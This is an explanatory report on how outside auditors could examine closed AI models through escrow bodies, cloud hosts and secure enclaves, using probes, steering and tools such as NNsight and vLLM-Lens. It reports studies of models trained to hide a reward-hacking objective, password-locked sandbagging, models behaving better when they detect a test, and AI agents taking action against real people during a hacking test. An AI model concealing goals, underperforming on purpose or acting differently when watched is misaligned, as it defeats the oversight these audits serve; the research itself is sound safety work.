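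An evaluation escrow body would hold secrets from both the developer and the evaluator. In the version that AI safety researchers have discussed online, the developer sends the body a copy of its model and the evaluator sends its private tests. The body runs the tests on a highly secure cluster, reports the result and proves that it has deleted everything. Competitors on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, similarly submit a model and receive its score on hidden data, but without the security. A simple escrow body that could not prove deletion by technical means might rely on strict confidentiality agreements.

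An escrow body would work better for a fixed test than for interpretability. A benchmark produces a score in one run, after which the body can delete the model. An auditor who studies activations usually looks at one result before deciding what to measure next, so the body might have to keep the weights for weeks. The model may also be hard to move, since developers run their largest models on custom infrastructure. One proposal is to leave the model in the developer's data centre and send an international inspector to set up the test there and make sure the developer keeps no copy of the questions. This would be a kind of embedded assessment overseen by a neutral party.

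The US government is supporting research on related methods. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a March 2026 agreement between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes free software for computing on other people's confidential data. They will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test must stay secret. They will use OpenMined's PySyft, which lets a researcher submit code to a data owner, who approves it, runs it and returns the answer. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards. The agreement does not create a facility or require developers to take part.

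Medical researchers have used this approach at scale. OpenSAFELY, which the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs with NHS England, lets researchers study general practitioners' patient records without seeing them. Researchers write their analysis and test it on dummy data. OpenSAFELY then runs the code in the data centres of the companies that already store the records for the practitioners, so the records never move to a new site. Trained staff check the results before release, and a public log shows what code has run. This is encouraging for the case for hosts as well as the case for neutral facilities, because the storage companies supply the machines while a university designs the rules and the software.

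The comparison with medical research fails when results have to be checked before release. An epidemiologist typically wants to know how many patients on a drug had a stroke, and a checker can see at a glance whether a number in the table is small enough to identify someone. An interpretability researcher may want the activations themselves. If a probe's training data consisted of 10,000 texts, with 8,000 activations for each, the researcher would be asking for 80 million numbers, and no checker could tell by reading them what someone could learn from them about the weights. Training the probe inside the facility and releasing only its accuracy would be closer to the medical case, but researchers would lose the free exploration that much interpretability work depends on.

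An audit may also give the owner of the confidential material a motive to tamper with it, because the company that supplies the model is the one being examined. In a study of strokes, the patients are not being judged, and few people would gain by falsifying their records.

Governments might be natural neutral operators, but the recent experience of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests other people's models and sells none, shows how hard the work is. In August 2026 it disclosed that AI agents given internet access for a test of hacking ability had taken sustained action against real people, and it paused its riskiest tests of this kind. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published in October, reports that the institute had tightened internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them,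 with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. It could then resume most of its testing. These changes are meant to contain a model's actions. A facility that held closed weights would also have to protect them from theft, and it would be an attractive target.

A government facility also belongs to one country. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new September models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had replied to a request for confirmation when the article appeared. If the report is right, the White House was unwilling to let a close ally's testers see certain models first, and it would surely be more reluctant to let them keep the weights.

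### What each arrangement costs

A developer that provides access to its own model also controls the examination, because it chooses which version of the model the auditor sees, which tools work on it and how long the access lasts. In 2025, after reviewing an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. Evaluators also want to be invited back, which gives them a reason to be agreeable even if the developer doesn't pay them.

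As remedies, Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer and evaluator agree on terms in advance, that the developer give a reason whenever it refuses a request, and that evaluators be able to take serious concerns to the board and eventually to a government body. A host might also help, without showing anyone the model's activations, by letting an evaluator working inside the developer check that the model under examination has the same fingerprint as the copy customers use. They would first have to agree on a file format, because the same weights in another format have a different fingerprint.

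Outside testing also has to be repeatable. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made this point about Anthropic's arrangement with METR. If one team works inside a company for eleven weeks and cannot publish most of its evidence, a second team will struggle to repeat the study. At a permanent facility, another auditor could run the same code on the same model and check whether the result holds.

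But the facility would have to guard its own copy of the weights and get a new one every few months as developers replaced their models. It would also need very large computers. Just holding the weights of a trillion-weight model, which take up 2 terabytes, would require at least 25 NVIDIA H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Computing a gradient for every weight and storing the gradients at the same precision would require another 2 terabytes. NDIF can spread such costs over many academic users, whereas a facility for closed models could admit only the few people the developers had approved.

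The facility's chips also have to suit the model. If a developer wrote its software for Google's or Amazon's chips, the facility would have to obtain the same kind or ask the developer to adapt the model. The auditor would have to check that an adapted version still behaved like the one on sale.

The operator could avoid much of this by renting machines from the cloud company that already serves the model. The operator could still control the audit software and the rules, as the University of Oxford does with OpenSAFELY. The weights would stay on the cloud company's hardware, so the operator would have to trust that company or find a way to block its access.

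## What activations and gradients add to an audit

Opening up a closed model, no matter who does it, is worth the expense and the risk to the weights only if auditors find faults they would otherwise miss. In 2024, the case for deeper access rested largely on reasoning about what each technique needs. Researchers have since given auditors different kinds of access and had them look for the same faults, with mixed results.

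### The argument from 2024

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts and read replies will miss important failures. They can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so they have to guess which ones matter. A model with a backdoor, for example, misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, which an auditor is unlikely to find by chance.

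Gradients make the search more efficient. A program can use them to estimate which change of wording would most increase the probability of a harmful answer, make that change and repeat. It often produces strings of gibberish that no human tester would think to try. Casper and colleagues noted that researchers first developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on an open-weight model, then tried the same strings on the closed ones. They took this as a sign of how useful gradients are, but it also means that outsiders got some of the benefit without any access to the closed models' internals.

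Their example for activations is a model that panders to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can compare its answers to self-declared conservatives and liberals, but cannot test every topic. If a probe could not detect from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the auditor would have better evidence that the model treats them alike. In practice the result would rarely be so clean, because a capable model almost certainly registers what users say about themselves. A probe can also fail because it is poorly made, even if the information is there.

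Casper and colleagues also described "de facto white-box" access, which is close to what a cloud host might offer. Auditors can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights, which is the only difference from full white-box access. The researchers said this permits gradient-based attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning, but conceded that nobody yet knew how to build an interface that was comprehensive, flexible and secure.

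Later research supported part of the argument. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Che and colleagues (2025) on tampering attacks, in which an evaluator alters the model's activations or weights rather than the prompt. Such attacks can uncover dangerous abilities that testing with prompts misses. If an ability returns after a little tampering, the developer had suppressed it without removing it. This difference matters most when users can fine-tune the model or thieves might steal it, because someone who can only send prompts cannot tamper with it this way.

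### Searching for a hidden objective

The best-known comparison of auditors comes from a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the flaws of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of those biases and conceal that it was doing so.

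*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the hidden objective. The team that failed had neither the weights nor the training data. The successful teams could search the training data, which contained the invented documents, as well as examine activations, so their success does not show that activations made the difference. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) says that success in the earlier work depended crucially on the training data, but a cloud host would not normally have that data.

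Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, went back to the same model with a new tool called a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short description in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned the model and read the descriptions of its activations. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found a description calling this a known bias of reward models.

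Without the training data, the agent identified the root cause in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the new tool and less than 3 per cent without it, even with other interpretability methods, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). This is the clearest evidence that activations can reveal a motive when the auditor has no training data, but the agent still failed in most attempts. When it could search the documents from the first stage of training, ordinary text search worked well and the new tool added nothing. A tool that read activations just before the middle of the model detected the concept of reward-model bias, but one that read them two-thirds of the way through did not. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

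The method also requires training two altered copies of the model, so access to activations alone isn't enough. A host would have to let the auditor train the copies on its machines or obtain a finished tool from the developer. With the developer's tool, the auditor would be relying on the audited company to translate its own model's activations.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of faults. They made 56 versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's geopolitical interests or excessive deference to users. They trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses each time and succeeded if any were right.

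| What the agent had | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and many varied replies that the agent's tool began for the model | 51.6% |
| Conversation and many varied passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The most successful tool did not use the model's internals. Chat services wrap each message in markers that show who is speaking. This tool left them out, so the model continued a document instead of answering as an assistant. A second AI model wrote a variety of openings for these documents. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were especially likely to reveal it.

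On the easiest models to audit, tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models trained most effectively not to confess, they lowered the rate by nearly four percentage points. Sometimes the auditing agent failed to use the evidence it had. In a model that cheated on coding tests, one tool found activations related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

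These results suggest that hosts could improve audits without exposing any internals. A host that runs the serving software could let approved auditors leave out the conversation markers or write the start of the model's reply. Ordinary customers may not have that control, and a developer might reasonably object to giving it to them because the same methods can bypass safety training.

Planted faults are an imperfect guide, however. Training a model narrowly on one strange habit can leave obvious traces in its activations, which makes tools that detect such traces seem better than they are. Clumsy training can also damage the model and make a tool seem worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) retrained 80 models that follow a hidden rule when answering questions such as whether to buy a car, using a gentler method that preserved more of their general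 ability. In the models whose general ability improved most, the hidden rule also became easier to recover with the logit lens, which converts activations partway through a model into likely next words. The size and even the direction of the error in earlier comparisons may therefore depend on the tool.

### Detecting deliberate underperformance

A model that hides its abilities can get the same poor test score as an honest, weaker model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest that the UK's AI Security Institute organised with FAR.AI and Anthropic to see whether auditors could tell the difference. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the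 auditors.

Cedar had learned to imitate a much smaller model. Asked to count the instruments in a list that included five trombones, it correctly answered 11 when it had the password. Without it, Cedar counted the trombones as one and answered 8, a mistake that any weak model might make.

The auditors had the weights and 160 person-hours. In the first phase they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception, but could not compute gradients or train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90 per cent sure that each honest model was underperforming, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probes did better than the transcripts and correctly indicated deception in one of the underperforming models on many tasks. But double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors did not know how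 much to trust the probes, so they largely disregarded this evidence.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question was enough to restore full performance on the tests where the two models had underperformed, but the auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's tests. Some honest models also improved, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. The auditors caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but still got only two of the five models right. Taylor and colleagues think that with more time they would probably have caught Oak and cleared another honest model.

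This is a strong argument for fine-tuning access when an evaluator mainly wants to know what a model can do. The evaluator can train away any underperformance and then measure the model's abilities, without seeing any activations or first establishing whether the model was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues caution that a password is an artificial way to hide an ability, and that a model that underperformed for its own reasons might be harder to correct.

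### Explaining faults that nobody planted

Real audits mostly concern behaviour that no researcher put there on purpose. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising behaviour from open-weight models and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma said that a piece of code produced random numbers from 2 to 9, when the range was actually 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies when two quantities in the code were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

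Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original exchange and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, it could also examine the audited model's activations with one of three tools, including the natural language autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions compared with reading the exchange alone. The result held for two audited models, for predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another AI model tried overnight to find better ways to use the tools.

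The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that actually mattered. Planted faults are easier to identify because they can leave something unusual in the activations. If researchers have trained a model to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor may be able to find a word in its activations that appears nowhere in the conversation. An ordinary feature of the prompt doesn't stand out in this way, even when it causes the behaviour.

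This is a serious result for anyone who hopes that reading activations will explain a model's everyday mistakes. But an auditor with black-box access can answer such a question by making the edit and running the model again. Karvonen and colleagues also had to exclude steering, because changing the activations would have come close to running the experiment. They treat their test as a stand-in for harder cases where no simple edit would answer the question.

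Interpretability can still suggest where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its activations represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian, which led them to suspect the training data. They later found training examples with prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues object that Claude could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour, both in this case and in three similar published ones. An auditor working through a host might have reached the same suspicion with or without activations, but only the developer could have confirmed it in the training data.

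More recent tests of autoencoders are somewhat more encouraging. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to judge things such as when a passage's author lived or what the author's native language was. It usually did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the passage, so the activations held information that the model could not readily report. But Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the passage alone. A strong model may therefore learn from a weaker one's text much of what the weaker one's activations would reveal. Auditors of the most capable closed models would have no stronger model to read the text, so activations might be more useful to them.

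Bazzani and Mossing also found that training an autoencoder for longer kept improving its reconstructions but made it worse at some audit tasks. The score optimised in training is therefore a poor sign of whether the autoencoder is fit for an audit.

Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, such as whether the audited model is keeping a secret, have similar problems. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how fine-tuning can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) examines what happens when an auditor does not know what to look for and so checks the oracle's most confident answers first. In a test with secret words, a correct answer ranked above an incorrect one about two times in three or better, compared with one in two by chance. That may save an auditor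 some time, but it is hardly enough to conclude that a model is hiding something.

### Models that recognise a test

The case for internal access has grown stronger because many models now detect when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test might behave differently with real users, so an auditor can learn less from its good behaviour.

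Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives figures from an experiment with OpenAI's o3, which sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed these remarks, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted similar remarks into other runs, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The researchers needed permission to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers do not have, but they did not need access to its activations.

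Editing the reasoning cannot help when the model has written nothing about a test. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview mentioned a test in 0.8 per cent of cases, while its activations suggested awareness without any mention in 6.5 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that autoencoder descriptions showed signs of awareness on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. In another test, which gave the model opportunities to delete important files, the descriptions showed signs of awareness in 16 per cent of cases, although the model never wrote that it suspected anything. The rate on real conversations was below 1 per cent.

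Nobody can check these figures directly against what the model registered, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them indirectly. When they rewrote test questions to sound like real requests, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same. It also rose when they strengthened the relevant activations and fell when they weakened them. But they sampled only 50 positions in each transcript and counted the model as aware if any one position showed signs of awareness, so the percentages depend on an arbitrary choice. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected less awareness than the model had openly expressed. The figures are better suited to comparing tests than to measuring how often a model knows it is being tested.

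Steering allows a more useful experiment. Anthropic weakened the activations associated with being tested in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, then reran its safety tests. Apollo Research says certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat. An auditor who saw only the original outputs would have judged both models too favourably, and could not have discovered the error by asking more questions of the same kind. Apollo Research argues that a developer that uses such steering in its own tests should offer outside evaluators an equivalent. Apollo is an outside evaluator and stands to benefit, but the request is modest, because a developer or host could provide a switch that weakens these activations without revealing them.

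The auditor would still have to check that steering had the intended effect, because it can also change behaviour by confusing the model. In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues managed to change the planned rhyme in a poem only about half the time, and some results were odd. A careful auditor would therefore repeat each test with a random vector of the same size and check whether the steered model could still do ordinary tasks. A new model would need a new vector and a new check of how strongly to apply it.

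Auditors have simpler ways to deal with evaluation awareness than reading activations. They can make their tests more realistic, or ask the model afterwards whether it thought the exchange was a test. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the follow-up question gives the model a chance to notice clues it had missed, and that a deceptive model might lie. If a model does not write down its suspicions, activations are the most direct evidence available, though they are hard to interpret.

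### The least access for each question

Most audit questions do not require the deepest access. Suppose an auditor wants to know how likely a model is to give one particular harmful answer, and the true rate is one in 10,000. With outputs alone, the auditor would need about 10,000 attempts on average to see that answer once. If the auditor can also see the model's probability for each successive token (piece of text) in the answer, they can multiply those probabilities to get the rate from a single run.

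The table below applies the same approach to other questions. Its entries are judgements based on the experiments above and on the techniques that Casper et al. and Charnock et al. describe. The last column shows only whether the auditor needs a copy of the weights, assuming that the developer agrees and the host has built the necessary tools.

| Audit question | Least access likely to answer it | Works without the weights leaving the host? |
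|---|---|---|
| Does the model misbehave in ordinary use? | Outputs | Yes |
| Does a certain detail of the prompt cause the behaviour? | Outputs, with repeated runs | Yes |
| Does the model have a habit that it denies? | Outputs, with control over how the prompt is laid out; activations sometimes help | Yes |
| How likely is one particular rare answer? | Token probabilities | Yes |
| Does the model recognise a test without writing so? | Activations | Yes |
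| How would it behave if it did not recognise the test? | Permission to change activations, or to edit the reasoning if it mentions the test | Yes |
| Which strange prompts would defeat its safety training? | Gradients | Yes, if the search runs on the host's machines |
| How well can it perform if it stops holding back? | Fine-tuning on correct examples | Yes, on a separate copy at the host |
| What hidden motive connects its odd habits? | Training data, or activations and the means to train copies of the model | Yes for activations and copies; the training data has to come from the developer |
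| Does the result hold on machines that neither the host nor the developer controls? | Full weights | No |

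## How interpretability works on a remotely hosted model

An auditor who cannot have a model's weights must send a description of the measurement to the company that runs the model, which carries it out on its own machines and returns the result over the network. Academics have studied open-weight models this way since 2024, and the software is now fast enough for models with hundreds of billions of weights. This approach works best for methods that read or change activations. Gradients are harder to offer, and the controls that a closed model would need still exist mostly as designs.

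### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants a probe that detects lying. The auditor first collects 2,000 short conversations. The model answers truthfully in half of them and follows an instruction to lie in the other half. The auditor sets aside 400 conversations to test the probe.

The auditor then has to decide which activations to request. A model passes the tokens of a text through its layers in order, which engineers call a forward pass. After each layer, every token has its own list of activations, which in a large model might be 8,000 numbers long. The auditor could ask to run each conversation through the model and collect the output of layer 40 at the last token of the reply. The best layer is rarely obvious in advance, so the auditor would probably request several and compare them.

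The server checks that the auditor is allowed to read layer 40, then runs the model. The first 39 layers compute as they would for any customer. When layer 40 finishes, an extra instruction copies the chosen 8,000 numbers to a separate area of memory. The server could stop the model there, because the probe does not need the later layers.

A simple way to build a probe is to compare average activations. For a layer with only two activations, if they average (3, 1) when the model lies and (1, 2) when it tells the truth, the difference is (2, −1). To score a new reply, the probe multiplies the first activation by 2 and the second by −1, then adds the results. The midpoint between the averages, (2, 1.5), scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 1.5 = 2.5, which becomes the threshold. A reply with activations (2, 1) scores 3, which is above the threshold, so the probe labels it a lie.

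The server can do all of this itself. It needs to keep only a running total for each group and can delete a conversation's activations as soon as it has added them to the total. It sends back only what the developer permits. That could be the activations for all 2,000 conversations, which would come to 16 million numbers, or 32 megabytes at two bytes each. It could also be just the probe, which is a list of 8,000 numbers and a threshold, or just the probe's accuracy on the 400 test conversations, which is a single number.

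A single accuracy figure reveals the least about the model, but it is also the hardest result to interpret. A probe with 95 per cent accuracy may only have learned to recognise the instruction to lie, which appears in half of the conversations. An auditor could check for this directly in the activations, but with only the accuracy would have to send another batch of conversations, perhaps ones in which the model is told to lie but tells the truth, and see how often the probe raises a false alarm. Once the probe works, it can stay on the server and score the model's replies in other tests.

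### NNsight and shared models

NNsight, the programming tool behind the academic service NDIF, lets a researcher write such a request in a few lines. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using a small version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The prompt is "The truth is the". The code sets three activations in one layer to 10 and saves the output, and the model's next word is "lie".

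The researcher writes this in PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks. Before running the code, NNsight records it as an intervention graph, a set of operations with links showing which result feeds into which. The model's calculation is a graph of the same kind, and NNsight connects the two. A getter carries a value out of the model into the researcher's calculation, and a setter carries a value back in. In the example, a getter picks up the input to part of a layer, a setter puts the three 10s into it, and another getter collects the model's output. The combined graph must not contain loops, so a researcher cannot change a layer using a value that the model later computes from that layer.

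NNsight then sends the graph to the server, which adds the extra steps to the forward pass. The server returns only the values the researcher's code marked for saving.

Because the experiment is separate from the model, many people can share one copy. On a conventional research cluster, each researcher reserves machines and loads the weights onto them, which is slow for a large model and leaves expensive chips idle between experiments. NDIF keeps the model loaded and accepts graphs from all users. One user's experiment can make the model lie without affecting the answers another user gets. Cloud hosts already share a loaded model among paying customers in much the same way, so to support audits, they would mainly need to attach graphs to some requests.

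NNsight's flexibility would be a problem for a closed model, however. Researchers can use it to compute gradients, update weights and run training loops, and a user could presumably save a block of weights like any other value. That is harmless if anyone can download the weights, but the host of a closed model would have to inspect each graph and reject any that would give the user too much access. The graph format should make this easier, because the server has the whole graph before anything runs, and a host could limit auditors to a list of approved operations.

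Requests must also name parts of the model. To change those three activations, a researcher must know that the model has a layer numbered 16 with a component called "down_proj". NNsight lets users check the sizes of the layers on their own computers before they send a job. A developer may regard those names and sizes as secret, so *Double Blind Evals* includes remote execution that hides the model's architecture as part of its next milestone for confidential evaluation.

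### vLLM-Lens and production speed

Standard NNsight runs models on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can be about ten times slower than vLLM, the serving program that many hosts use. In April 2026, UK AISI released vLLM-Lens, which adds interpretability functions to vLLM.

The auditor sends an ordinary prompt with extra settings. Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, the tool's documentation, describes one setting that lists the layers whose activations the server should return. Another supplies a steering vector, its strength, and the layers and tokens to which the server should apply it. vLLM-Lens then attaches hooks, short pieces of Python code that run as each chosen layer runs. The hooks read or change the residual stream, the activations that each layer receives, adds to and passes on.

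A production server handles many prompts at once, which complicates this. Suppose three requests arrive with five, three and seven tokens. vLLM stacks them into a block of 15 rows and runs the whole block through each layer. If only the second user asked for activations, the hook has to copy only rows 6 to 8. vLLM records where each request begins, and vLLM-Lens reads that record at every step. An auditor can therefore steer the model in one conversation, apply a probe in another and just ask questions in a third, all in the same batch. But if a bug shifted the row numbers on a server that also handled customers, the auditor would receive a customer's activations. A cautious host would probably give auditors a separate copy of the model.

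Hosts also have to divide large models among many chips. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip some of the layers, while tensor parallelism gives each chip a slice of every layer. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, expert parallelism spreads the specialised parts, called "experts", across chips. Data parallelism runs several complete copies of the model. vLLM-Lens supports all four. Under tensor parallelism, every chip has to apply a steering vector, because each one continues the calculation with the changed activations. Only one chip has to copy the residual stream out, because the chips combine their results and all have the same values.

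AISI measured the speed of vLLM-Lens with OPT-30B, an older open-weight model from Facebook. The model wrote 1,000 replies while each tool saved one layer's activations for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers alone, 10.6 times as fast as the then-current version of NNsight for vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, another interpretability library. It was about 20 per cent slower than vLLM with no tool attached. These figures may overstate its advantage, since the developers had tuned vLLM-Lens on the same cluster. An NNsight update then in development matched its speed on one chip but was 1.9 times slower on four.

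AISI's test on larger models is closer to a real audit, and it shows that once an auditor has a probe, running it on a very large model is quick. AISI applied three lie-detection probes to 371 role-playing conversations. This took just under six minutes for GLM-5 (745 billion weights) on 20 NVIDIA H100 chips, and less than four and a half minutes for Kimi K2.5 (a trillion weights) on 16.

vLLM-Lens gives up flexibility in return. It works only on the residual stream, and anyone who wants to reach another part of the model has to edit the tool's source code. Its documentation recommends NNsight or TransformerLens to researchers who need more freedom. A host might prefer the narrower tool, because it could review a short menu of operations once instead of checking every new graph.

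*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a newer tool from the interpretability site Neuronpedia that offers more options at a similar speed and also runs on vLLM by default. It can read and change activations at 34 points, which have the same names in every supported model. A host could publish standard names like these without revealing how the developer's code labels its parts, although the length of each result would still show the size of the layer. Neuronpedia compared the tool's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other tools. An auditor working remotely would find it hard to notice such errors, so a host would have to run similar comparisons and publish them.

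### What an inference server can and cannot do

Hosts build their servers for inference, which uses only forward passes. Many interpretability methods need nothing more.

| Method | What the server has to do | Possible on a server built only for inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Copy activations from a layer | Yes |
| Steering | Add a vector to the activations | Yes |
| Activation patching | Put activations from one run into another | Yes, if the interface accepts replacement values |
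| Logit lens | Apply the model's last step to activations from an earlier layer | Yes, if the interface allows the extra calculation |
| Sparse autoencoder | Run a small additional network on the activations | Yes, once someone has trained it |
| Activation oracle | Insert activations into a retrained version of the model | Yes, once someone has trained it |
| Gradient-based attribution | Run a backward pass for each answer | Usually not |
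| Gradient search for harmful prompts | Run many backward passes, changing the prompt each time | Usually not |
| Fine-tuning | Run backward passes and change the weights | No, it needs a separate copy and training software |

In a backward pass, the computer works back through the layers from the output, calculating how much each number affected the result. This requires the activations from the forward pass. Training software keeps them, but an inference server normally overwrites them soon after the next layer has used them, which leaves more memory for other customers' requests. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token in each layer, storing these activations for a 1,000-token prompt would take about 1.3 gigabytes, and a real backward pass also needs other intermediate values. The computer can save memory by recalculating some values, but this takes longer. Inference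 servers also rely on specialised fast routines, many of which have no backward version.

Training a probe only requires running the model forwards. Some methods use gradients to adjust the probe's parameters and reduce its errors, but these are gradients of the small probe, which the server or the auditor can compute after the model has finished running.

An auditor could estimate the model's gradients by changing one activation slightly and running the model again. For a list of 8,192 activations, that would take 8,192 extra runs. A backward pass computes all the gradients at once and typically takes about as much compute as two forward passes. A host that wanted to offer gradients would therefore do better to run a second copy of the model on software that supports them, such as NNsight. That copy would be slower, and someone would have to check that its outputs matched those of the copy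 customers use.

Server optimizations can interfere with even a simple probe. When several prompts begin with the same text, vLLM can reuse its earlier computation for that text, so a hook has no new activations to copy for those tokens. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system that monitors activations and can block a model's reply. The system avoids this problem by reading the last token of the prompt, which vLLM always recomputes. If a probe needed every token, the host would have to turn off this reuse for the auditor's requests.

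### A design for closed models

All these tools are designed for users who are allowed to see everything the model computes. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds the controls that a closed model would need. The result, which the paper calls "de facto glass-box" evaluation, is meant for finding suppressed abilities, hidden mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that a developer has failed to remove properly.

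The design runs the model on confidential hardware, and auditors access it through a standard set of functions called the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface. Results pass through a governed egress pipeline, which limits how much an auditor could extract from the model. The paper also includes a formal threat model, which describes what attackers might try, and an analysis of the remaining risks.

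Pour Demain's white paper, the source of the design that Tinfoil helped test, describes the same main parts. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, its egress controls would monitor outgoing data as well as restrict it.

The lie-detection experiment shows how these parts might fit together. The auditor and the developer would agree on the code, and the enclave would load the weights and the 2,000 conversations. The interface would accept a request for layer 40's activations and refuse one for a block of weights. The server would train the probe inside the enclave and pass the results to the egress pipeline. The pipeline would presumably release the probe's accuracy and might release the probe itself, but would probably hold back the 16 million activations. The right limit depends on how much each kind of result reveals about the weights.

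The ICML paper and the white paper probably come from the same project. They share a design, and both continue an argument from *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025). Farrell was at Pour Demain, where Alejandro Tlaie later worked on secure outside evaluations. The evidence is not conclusive, because the ICML abstract does not mention Pour Demain, and OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) does not list the ICML paper among Tlaie's key publications.

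The ICML paper calls its three ways of arranging the machines "deployment topologies". The abstract does not name them, but the obvious candidates are placing the machines in the developer's own data centre, with a cloud host or in a neutral facility. These would not be equivalent even with confidential hardware. In the developer's data centre, for example, the auditor would have to trust hardware held by the company being audited.

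The paper describes the instrumentation layer as "a concrete design that requires implementation and empirical validation" and suggests starting with a small pilot facility. OpenMined and Pour Demain put a proposal for a European pilot on the programme of a Brussels event in November 2026, with staff from the EU's AI Office on the panel.

### What it costs to read activations in an enclave

Pour Demain tested part of the plan on GLM-5.1. It ran vLLM-Lens inside an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 chips and also demonstrated the access controls from its white paper. The test showed that an existing tool can read a very large model's activations in an enclave. It provides little evidence about computing input gradients or analyzing experts, because vLLM-Lens works only on the residual stream.

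McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential computing slowed the model by 33 to 38 per cent with the hooks attached, compared with about 5 to 7 per cent in normal use. They attribute most of the difference to losing CUDA Graphs, the recordings that serving software normally replays for each token. A replay skips the hooks, which are Python code, so vLLM-Lens has to use the slower eager mode, which sends each operation separately. The AI chips still compute at full speed inside an enclave, but eager mode produces far more traffic that needs encryption.

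The published timings separate these effects:

| Set-up | Confidential computing off | Confidential computing on | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 0.049 s (11%) |
| vLLM in eager mode, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 0.525 s (33%) |
| vLLM-Lens in eager mode | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 0.601 s (38%) |

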